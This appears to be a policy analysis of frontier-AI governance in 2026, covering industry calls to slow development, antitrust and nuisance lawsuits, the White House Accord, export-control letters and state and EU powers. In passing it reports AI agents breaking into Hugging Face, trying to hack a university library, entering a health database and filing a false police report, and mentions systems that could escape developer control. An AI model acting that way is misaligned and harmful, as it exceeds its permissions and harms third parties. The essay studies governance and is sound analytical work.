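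### What the other leaders agreed to

Musk, whose company had been missing from the July list, responded within about an hour. "Dario is right," he wrote. Altman followed at 12:30: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Hassabis, who like Musk promised nothing specific, wrote that evening that Amodei's direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

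Altman said pacing meant that AI would still progress rapidly but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) had significant costs that were worth paying, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He welcomed the idea of federal safety standards, but said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He also warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had gone somewhat further and promised to support international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

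Altman's definition would be hard to enforce. Outsiders can see how fast OpenAI moves, but not how fast it would have moved without the extra safety work. The company could release better models more often than ever and still say, perhaps truthfully, that it was pacing itself. A limit that rivals could rely on would have to be based on something an inspector can measure, such as the computing power used in a training run or the time between finishing a model and using it for research.

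Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed any coordinated slowdown, although the company's chief scientist had signed the July statement. In an assurance problem, one holdout as large as Meta could undo the others' restraint.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI and Anthropic took further steps separately that autumn. OpenAI paused training a second time in response to problems with its own models, and Anthropic adopted evaluators, a training delay and a waiting period.

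OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026 because Altman thought it could do its safety work better as a private company, but it still sought money from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its share offering. Raising money brings in more investors who expect rapid growth, but it does not prove that a company is speeding up, since safety work also needs computers and staff.

Agreeing on a common standard proved harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that by the third week of October, Altman had walked OpenAI's employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicted that the company would discover how difficult it was to get all the frontier developers to agree. On November 30, Amodei still described shared speed limits as "an early outline" of possible legislation.

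These events do not show whether AI development as a whole slowed down after September. Release dates are a poor guide, because a model released in the autumn may have done most of its training before then. A pause at one company also does not show how much work continued there or elsewhere. Better evidence would be when each developer started its large training runs and how much of its computing power it used to make models more capable. An embedded evaluator could find that out at one company, but comparing developers would require similar access to all of them.

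### Why they asked

Many of the July signers' comments suggest that they wanted to slow down but could not. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now half wished it were harder. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also notes that AI shares fell after the September announcements, when both companies were planning to go public. Executives who cared only about their share price would have had little reason to choose that message.

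David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit) or else "an election-season psyop". The timing gave him some grounds for suspicion, since congressional elections were 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

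Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity because, with the payoffs in either of the earlier tables, an honest company might refuse to slow down alone just as a cynical one would. Steps that a company can take whatever its rivals do are better evidence, such as letting in evaluators, supporting heavy penalties for its own failures and ending its lobbying against outside audits. OpenAI's record on these is mixed, since it promised to let in evaluators in the same month that Bores criticised its efforts to weaken state audit rules.

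Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down together, because it was ahead. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion, and that it wanted the government to require testing and auditing practices it had already adopted. But the leaders of OpenAI and Musk's company agreed with Amodei, even though their companies had little reason to protect Anthropic's lead. Their agreement counts against the suspicion that the plan served only Anthropic. The plan could still have served the largest developers as a group, since all three companies might benefit from rules that newcomers could not afford to follow.

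Another possibility is that the companies wanted somebody else to take the blame. Wildeford told Nolan that the companies wanted the option to slow down, with a third party's support when the time came. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued that democratic processes, rather than individual laboratories, should decide how fast AI progresses. That principle is sound, since the public bears much of the risk, but it is also convenient for the companies. If a government ordered a slowdown, executives could tell investors they had no choice, and if it never did, they could say after a disaster that they had asked for one.

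The first of these excuses might help, because an outside order would let a cautious chief executive slow down without losing the job to a bolder one. The second should carry little weight. Thompson holds people responsible for the decisions that were theirs to make, and a company that has asked for limits on the whole industry still decides which of its own models to train, test and release in the meantime.

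These motives can coexist. Karpf, one of Amodei's harshest critics, believes both that Amodei is sincere and that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions".

### Karpf's objection

Karpf mainly objects to company heads setting the pace at all, however good their intentions. His example is the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them do, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company sooner or later. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from the same investors who funded Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be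 revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

Karpf would rather rely on penalties. He argues in his newsletter that if the law made AI companies liable when their products hacked someone, and the government enforced it strictly, the companies would quickly slow themselves down to avoid "being fined out of existence".

Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is too strong, because the companies had asked for outside control. The July signers addressed the US government, and Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer. In November, Amodei also wrote that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules than Congress in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes these passages and agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but not sufficient. A company cannot pay more than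 it is worth, so the threat of damages should deter a break-in at another company much better than it deters a catastrophe whose damages would be many times the developer's worth.

Karpf's worry about who writes the rules and who controls the evidence is harder to answer. Amodei acknowledges part of the problem. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei's remedy is embedded evaluators, who could tell the public things that a company would prefer to leave out. But as long as their access depends on the company's consent, the company can send them away, and they cannot make it fix what they find.

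## Two lawsuits: one against slowing down, one to force a halt

The AI companies' calls for joint restraint led to two lawsuits with opposite aims. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for agreeing to slow down. On November 12, four nonprofits sued the same four developers and Meta, asking a judge to make them stop building more capable models.

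### The subscribers' suit

The subscribers' case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They are suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade. They want treble damages (three times what customers lost) and an injunction against the alleged pact.

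*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They have no leaked emails or minutes of meetings, whereas most plaintiffs in such cases have to uncover a secret deal.

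*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. It also reports that on September 15, OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This is better evidence than the public statements because the companies were working together, though they may only have been discussing safety.

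The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' own statements prove they knew the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. But a company that wanted only lawful cooperation would also have asked where the limits were.

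The subscribers oppose rivals setting the pace among themselves, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself and that the companies may ask the government for rules or an exemption. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if the companies control safety through private agreements.

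### Why rivals may not agree to hold back

Suppose a town has two bakeries. If both agree to bake less, bread becomes scarce and they can charge more. Each is tempted to break the deal by selling extra loaves at the high price. The payoffs follow the same pattern as in the first table, but competition law deliberately keeps the bakers in the outcome that is worse for both, because their customers gain from the rivalry.

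An agreement to improve a product more slowly can harm customers in the same way. They wait longer for something better, and no seller loses business to a faster rival. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Unlike competition between bakers, competition between AI companies may also endanger people who never buy the product. A slowdown could therefore cheat subscribers while protecting everyone else. Competition law deals well with the harm to subscribers but has little room to consider the protection of others.

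American courts judge agreements between rivals in two ways. They condemn the most harmful kinds, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without asking whether the particular deal did any damage. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also has benefits for competition, such as a better product.
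3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

Safety counts in the second step only if it makes the product more attractive to buyers. The Supreme Court made this clear in a 1978 case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already chosen competition. Anyone who thought competition itself was dangerous had to persuade Congress to make an exception.

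Amodei's case for joint limits resembles the engineers' defence, since he too thinks competition pushes companies to move faster than is safe. The companies would do better to argue that customers want reliable AI and that common safety standards help provide it. That argument works well for an agent that might delete a customer's files, but less well for a catastrophe, because subscribers bear hardly more of that risk than anyone else.

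### What the subscribers still have to prove

The plaintiffs must first prove an agreement. Companies do not violate Section 1 merely by behaving alike, so a court will look for signs that they committed to a common plan. None of the four leaders publicly named a speed or a date. An agreement can be illegal even if it is vague, but four executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it.

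The harm is also hard to measure. According to Levine, the plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so they overpay if the pact slows those improvements and the price stays the same. For example, if a $20 monthly subscription would have cost $18 with slower progress priced in, the overcharge would be $2 a month, and treble damages would be $6. To calculate the real figure, a court would have to know how fast the models would have improved without the pact, which outsiders cannot observe. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement was too recent to have affected any product, but say it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release.

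A federal judge in California has already dismissed part of an antitrust suit by another group of ChatGPT users, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. In the dismissed claim, the users accused Microsoft of weakening OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The *Buist* plaintiffs allege quite different conduct, so the ruling is only a mild warning to them.

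By early October, the four companies had received the complaint but had not answered it. Their answers were due mid-month, and the court set a first case conference for December 23.

Even if the suit fails, it may discourage companies from slowing down on their own, which the plaintiffs consider lawful. Anthropic presented its November training delay as its own decision. But because Amodei had publicly called for a joint slowdown, the plaintiffs could cite the delay as evidence that the companies were carrying out the alleged pact. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to slow down quietly or not at all. In an assurance problem, however, rivals need to see each other's restraint, because each will slow down only if it expects the others to.

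### What rivals can do together

The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies agree about. The table shows the usual position under US law, though the details of an agreement can change it.

| Conduct | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company slows down by itself | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Rivals jointly ask the government for limits | Low | The law protects petitions to government |
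| Rivals obey a statute or court order | Low | The government made the decision |
| Rivals develop common safety tests | Usually low | Each still decides what to build and when |
| Rivals warn one another about dangerous model behaviour | Usually low | Higher if they also share release plans or prices |
| Rivals agree on a maximum speed or on release dates | High | They give up competing on improvement |

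An official's informal encouragement is not enough for the third row, because companies that agree to restrain trade with a government's approval but without legal authority can still be liable. Sharing information can also violate antitrust law. A ProMarket article warned that a safety alliance of large technology companies risked violating Section 1 with its plan to exchange sensitive information.

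Embedded evaluators seem fairly safe by this standard if each company hires its own and the evaluators do not share one company's plans with another. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because each can see the other's progress. The information that would make a slowdown stable is therefore close to what competition lawyers least want rivals to exchange. An independent body could reduce this conflict by telling companies only whether the others had kept within a limit, though the limit would still need a lawful basis.

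### The argument over an exemption

The companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which goes further than Amodei's narrow waiver, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By calling the request "moat-digging", the administration accuses the companies of trying to protect their business from competitors.

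Like Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, the accusation has some merit. But a speed limit could protect both the leaders from competition and the public from an accident, so the companies' motives don't determine whether it would be a good idea. Who sets the limit and whether newcomers have a say matter more.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". If the companies can hold useful talks under existing law, the lack of an exemption is a poor excuse for not holding them. The table supports Hanley and Rao on tests and warnings, but it does not support a private agreement on speed.

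The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a safety slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the competition authorities, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Their reasons varied:

- One thought that the ordinary rule of reason could deal with legitimate cooperation, and recalled how often industries had used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.
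- Another believed that the engineers' case might forbid judges to trade competition for safety, and feared that companies would soon ask them to consider other social goals too.
- A third wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to keep it safe.
- One contributor did accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

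Several of them recommended *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure companies that want to share tests, but it does not stop customers from suing, as they did in *Buist*. It would help least with an agreement on a speed limit, which carries the most risk. Companies that made one could still face treble damages even with the department's approval, and only legislation could remove that risk.

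### The nonprofits' suit

The nonprofits want a court to impose a limit that the companies may not lawfully agree on. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

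The California nonprofits are asking for two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would forbid each developer to build or deploy anything more capable than the best system it had on the day the suit was filed. The other would restrict recursive self-improvement by forbidding the developers to let AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

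California's Unfair Competition Law makes this possible, at least in theory. It covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, whether or not the practice harms a competitor. A plaintiff can point to a breach of another law and ask a judge to stop the practice. The nonprofits say the companies are creating a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. A factory that pollutes a town's air is a typical example.

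Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing AGI or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Hacking is already illegal when a person does it, but no statute clearly forbids a company from developing AGI.

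The plaintiffs' evidence consists largely of incidents and warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face break-in. It then describes agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote AI executives, including Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Musk, who has spoken of "civilization destruction".

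Anthropic's share prospectus may be more useful to the plaintiffs in court. The company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Judges usually award damages after an injury and forbid conduct in advance only when damages would not be enough. If no insurer or company could pay for the harm, the plaintiffs have a good argument for an injunction.

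No defendant had responded by November 13, and no court had ruled.

### Obstacles to a halt

The nonprofits must show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but the groups would still have to connect their spending to each company's conduct.

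A larger difficulty is that the catastrophe has not happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether anyone can sue to prevent one. Courts can forbid a nuisance before it starts, but they generally want the harm to be close to certain, and a 25 percent chance that the future goes badly is far from that. That estimate is also about AI in general, not Anthropic's next model. The incidents did happen, but a judge could respond by ordering better containment and monitoring, without forbidding further progress.

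The companies can also argue that the decision belongs to lawmakers. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which suggests that its legislature expected them to continue developing AI. California judges also sometimes refuse to decide complex questions of economic policy under the Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits can answer that the requirement to publish a safety plan doesn't permit companies to endanger the public.

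If the nonprofits won, the judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at programming and worse at biology, and a company can make an existing model more useful by improving the software around it. The court would need agreed tests and somebody to run them. The order would also hold each of the five developers at its present level, preserving their ranking while developers outside the case, including those in China, caught up.

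Even so, a court order would bind five leading rivals at once, backed by fines for contempt, so none of them could justify continuing by saying that the other four would. It would also protect them from suits like *Buist*, because obeying a judge is not an agreement between competitors. A settlement in which the five companies negotiated with the nonprofits to set a shared limit on the pace of development would give them less protection, since private parties cannot exempt themselves from antitrust law by settling a lawsuit.

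### Can a court answer for a trajectory?

Several states have also sued OpenAI, but they ask for less than the nonprofits do. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the same Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance claim, but focuses on the Hugging Face break-in. The state argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Florida and a group of eight other states want limits on OpenAI's future models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

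| Who is suing | What they want | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| California | Penalties and an injunction over OpenAI's conduct | Did OpenAI test its models carelessly? |
| Florida | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight | Is OpenAI unfit to develop models unsupervised? |
| Eight states | Penalties, and no self-improving OpenAI models unless aligned with human values | Can OpenAI show that a model is aligned? |
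| The nonprofits | No more capable models from five developers | Is further progress itself unlawful? |

Courts routinely answer questions like California's. The case has dated events, logs, a victim and a standard of care, and the judge can order specific repairs. Alignment is much harder to judge, since OpenAI's chief scientist says that no lab has solved it well enough. The nonprofits' question hardly concerns past conduct. To answer it, a judge would have to weigh the dangers of AI against its benefits for millions of people who are not parties to the case.

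Judges have faced similar requests about climate change. In 2011, the US Supreme Court rejected a federal nuisance suit that asked judges to cap the emissions of five electricity producers, because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. That reason would not defeat the nonprofits, because no federal agency has a comparable job for AI and they rely on state law anyway. But the court also thought an expert agency was better equipped than individual judges to set such limits, and that concern applies at least as strongly to AI.

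A Dutch case comes closer. In 2021, a court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found insufficient grounds to impose a particular percentage. It also reasoned that if Shell stopped reselling other producers' fuel, competitors would take over the trade. An AI developer could argue the same about its rivals, though less convincingly when four of them are defendants in the same case.

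The comparison suggests that a court can hold a company to a duty of care more easily than it can choose a speed for an industry. Enforcing that duty may still affect the speed. If judges made every developer pay for break-ins and prove that its test environments were secure, careless development would become slower and more expensive, which is roughly what Karpf wants. Judges would then be influencing the course of AI development case by case, without anyone having decided what that course should be.

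Judges are more accountable than the companies in that they must give public reasons and higher courts can overturn them. San Francisco's judges also face elections, while federal judges serve for life. But a judge would not have to answer for a disaster that happened after they refused to order a halt, or for medicines that arrived late because they ordered one.

Courts can also obtain information that other outsiders cannot. If either suit survives the companies' first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. In *Buist*, they would want to know what the companies agreed and whether any had slowed down.

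## The White House Accord and the powers governments already hold

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives promised to control and audit their own models. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, and the accord created none. But in June his administration had used export law to make Anthropic take two models offline. California and the European Commission also have some power over developers.

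### What the companies signed

The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI (SpaceX's AI division) and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Brockman signed for OpenAI because its chief executive was speaking at the company's developer conference that day. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he told federal agencies the same day to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord therefore covers today's frontier models as well as future systems far more capable than people.

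Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems. They also cover biological and chemical threats.
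2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

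The four layers might have helped OpenAI in July. An internal team responsible for checking the controls should have noticed that the company's monitoring software was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A board committee could also have heard the two employees whose warnings the executives dismissed.

The accord only requires auditors to assess whether controls are "operating as intended". If a company designs weak controls, an auditor can truthfully report that they work as intended. Annual visits by an auditor would also seem to satisfy the accord, although they would provide much less scrutiny than embedded evaluators.

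### What happens if a company breaks it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no penalty, and nobody has the authority to declare a breach or the job of enforcing it. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the report would go to the company's own directors, and the public might never learn of the failure unless somebody leaked the report.

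*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a *Newsweek* commentary that objected to regulating AI through morality, arguing that AI cannot conceive of morality and that few people associate it with boardrooms. The first objection misses the point, because the people who run the companies made the promise. The second is fairer, because Anthropic withdrew a much more precise promise in February and the main consequence was criticism.

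Existing law could still give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can sue a company for deceiving its customers, for example by advertising outside audits that never took place. In California, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so one that copied the four layers into its framework would be legally required to follow them. But it could later revise the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

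### Responsibility for a product and for a race

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, according to Basu. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

A person can accept responsibility by taking on a job, or by agreeing to bear the consequences if it goes badly. The signers took on a job, but that alone does not make them accountable to anyone for how well they do it.

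The job they accepted is also smaller than Sacks's phrase suggests. According to the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Every captain in a fishing fleet can keep a seaworthy boat and pass every inspection while the fleet as a whole catches fish faster than the fish can breed. No captain has broken a promise, because none promised anything about the total catch. Similarly, every company could pass its audits while AI as a whole advanced too fast for governments or alignment researchers to keep up. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk is a danger of this kind.

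Each developer's responsibility for its own product can still affect the pace of the field. If every developer refused to continue training until it had adequate controls, the field could move no faster than its safety work, like the firms that stay at the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That would require a common standard for adequate controls and a way for each company to check that the others were meeting it. The companies' regular meetings might produce a standard, but the accord does not require them to share their audit results with one another.

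The companies' promise does not relieve the government of responsibility. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That policy may be reasonable, but officials chose it and should answer for it if self-policing fails.

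### The June order and its secret threshold

The administration already had a way to examine models before their release. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, mainly to strengthen the country's defences against hacking. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review that works as follows:

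1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides on the basis of classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
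4. The government and the developer choose the partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Officials completed the framework in August but did not publish it.

The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. It provides no new money and no procedure for stopping a model that reviewers consider too dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow and that the review might be too short.

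Two other limits matter for the race. The tests cover hacking, so a model that was especially good at designing biological weapons or doing AI research could fall below the threshold. The 30-day review depends on a planned release, so it would not have covered the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

The NSA has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass and hackers could learn which tasks AI does well. But a government can still publish the pass mark, the number of models it has tested and what it did about those that passed the threshold. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers are strict or treat every company alike.

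Some accountability survives secrecy, because Congress's intelligence committees can examine classified programmes and question the officials who run them. But voters and independent researchers cannot judge decisions they know nothing about, and the order gives no one a right to enforce it in court. Secrecy also does little to build trust between rivals, since a company cannot learn from a secret review whether the others are holding back.

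### The letter that took two models offline

On June 2, Trump signed an order that said it could not be used to create a licensing system. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, wherever that person lived and even if Anthropic employed them. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

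The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, but the company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models. About two weeks later, the department dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The article calls export controls a "blunt tool".

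The department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this power probably does not cover access to an AI model, because export rules apply when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner, and the department has said that potential access alone is not a release. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to make controlled items. According to the essay, however, the letter was about the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

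The letter worked almost immediately, whatever its legal basis. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The federal government can evidently stop a release when it wants to. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that the letter and the request created a de facto licensing system.

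But it did so without giving a reason, and to one company at a time. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some people suspected that the government was singling the company out. Without a published reason, nobody outside the government can tell whether it was taking a sensible precaution or acting on a political grudge. Just Security argues that the Commerce Department could end this speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models had the same weakness. The guidance would also help other developers protect their models.

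The letter also did not forbid Anthropic from training models. American staff could keep building the next one, although a lasting ban on access for foreign employees might have slowed the work considerably.

### Who else could order a change of course

Several other authorities have some power over frontier developers. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Authority | Main power | When it applies | Can it stop a training run? |
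|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreigners get access to a model | Now, though the legal basis is disputed | Not directly |
| FTC | Ask for orders against unfair or deceptive practices | Now | Only if the training is part of such a practice |
| California | Fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law | Since January 1, 2026 | No |
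| New York | Fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | From January 1, 2027 | No |
| European Commission | Evaluate a model, demand safeguards, restrict or withdraw it in the EU, and impose fines | Since August 2, 2026 | Not directly |

The FTC has occasionally made companies delete AI models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum had to destroy facial recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. In theory, the commission could seek a similar order against a frontier developer that had lied about safety, but it would have to show how deleting the model related to the lie.

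Federal prosecutors can charge people who break into computers. Trump's June order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases in which they use AI. But the main hacking law applies to people who break in intentionally or knowingly, so prosecutors would struggle if an AI agent broke in without anyone at the company wanting it to.

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. That last duty is unusual because the state learns about models that the company has not released. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that companies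 may remove trade secrets from what they publish.

The state has no systematic way to check any of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough." The fines are far too small to outweigh what a company like OpenAI could gain from racing. California's attorney general can ask for more under other laws, as in the suit over the Hugging Face break-in.

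New York's law, the RAISE Act, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee the developers. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, with stricter bills failing and modest bills that mirror what companies already do becoming law. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

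The European Commission has more formal power than any of these states. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require safeguards. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

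These powers depend on access to the European market. A developer willing to lose its European customers could keep training in the United States, and the act may not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research. But few developers would want to give up such a large market, and a company that plans to sell a model there must consider the model's risks during development. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can dismiss it, and to the EU's courts, which can overturn its decisions. Those decisions would also affect people outside Europe, who have no comparable control over the Commission.

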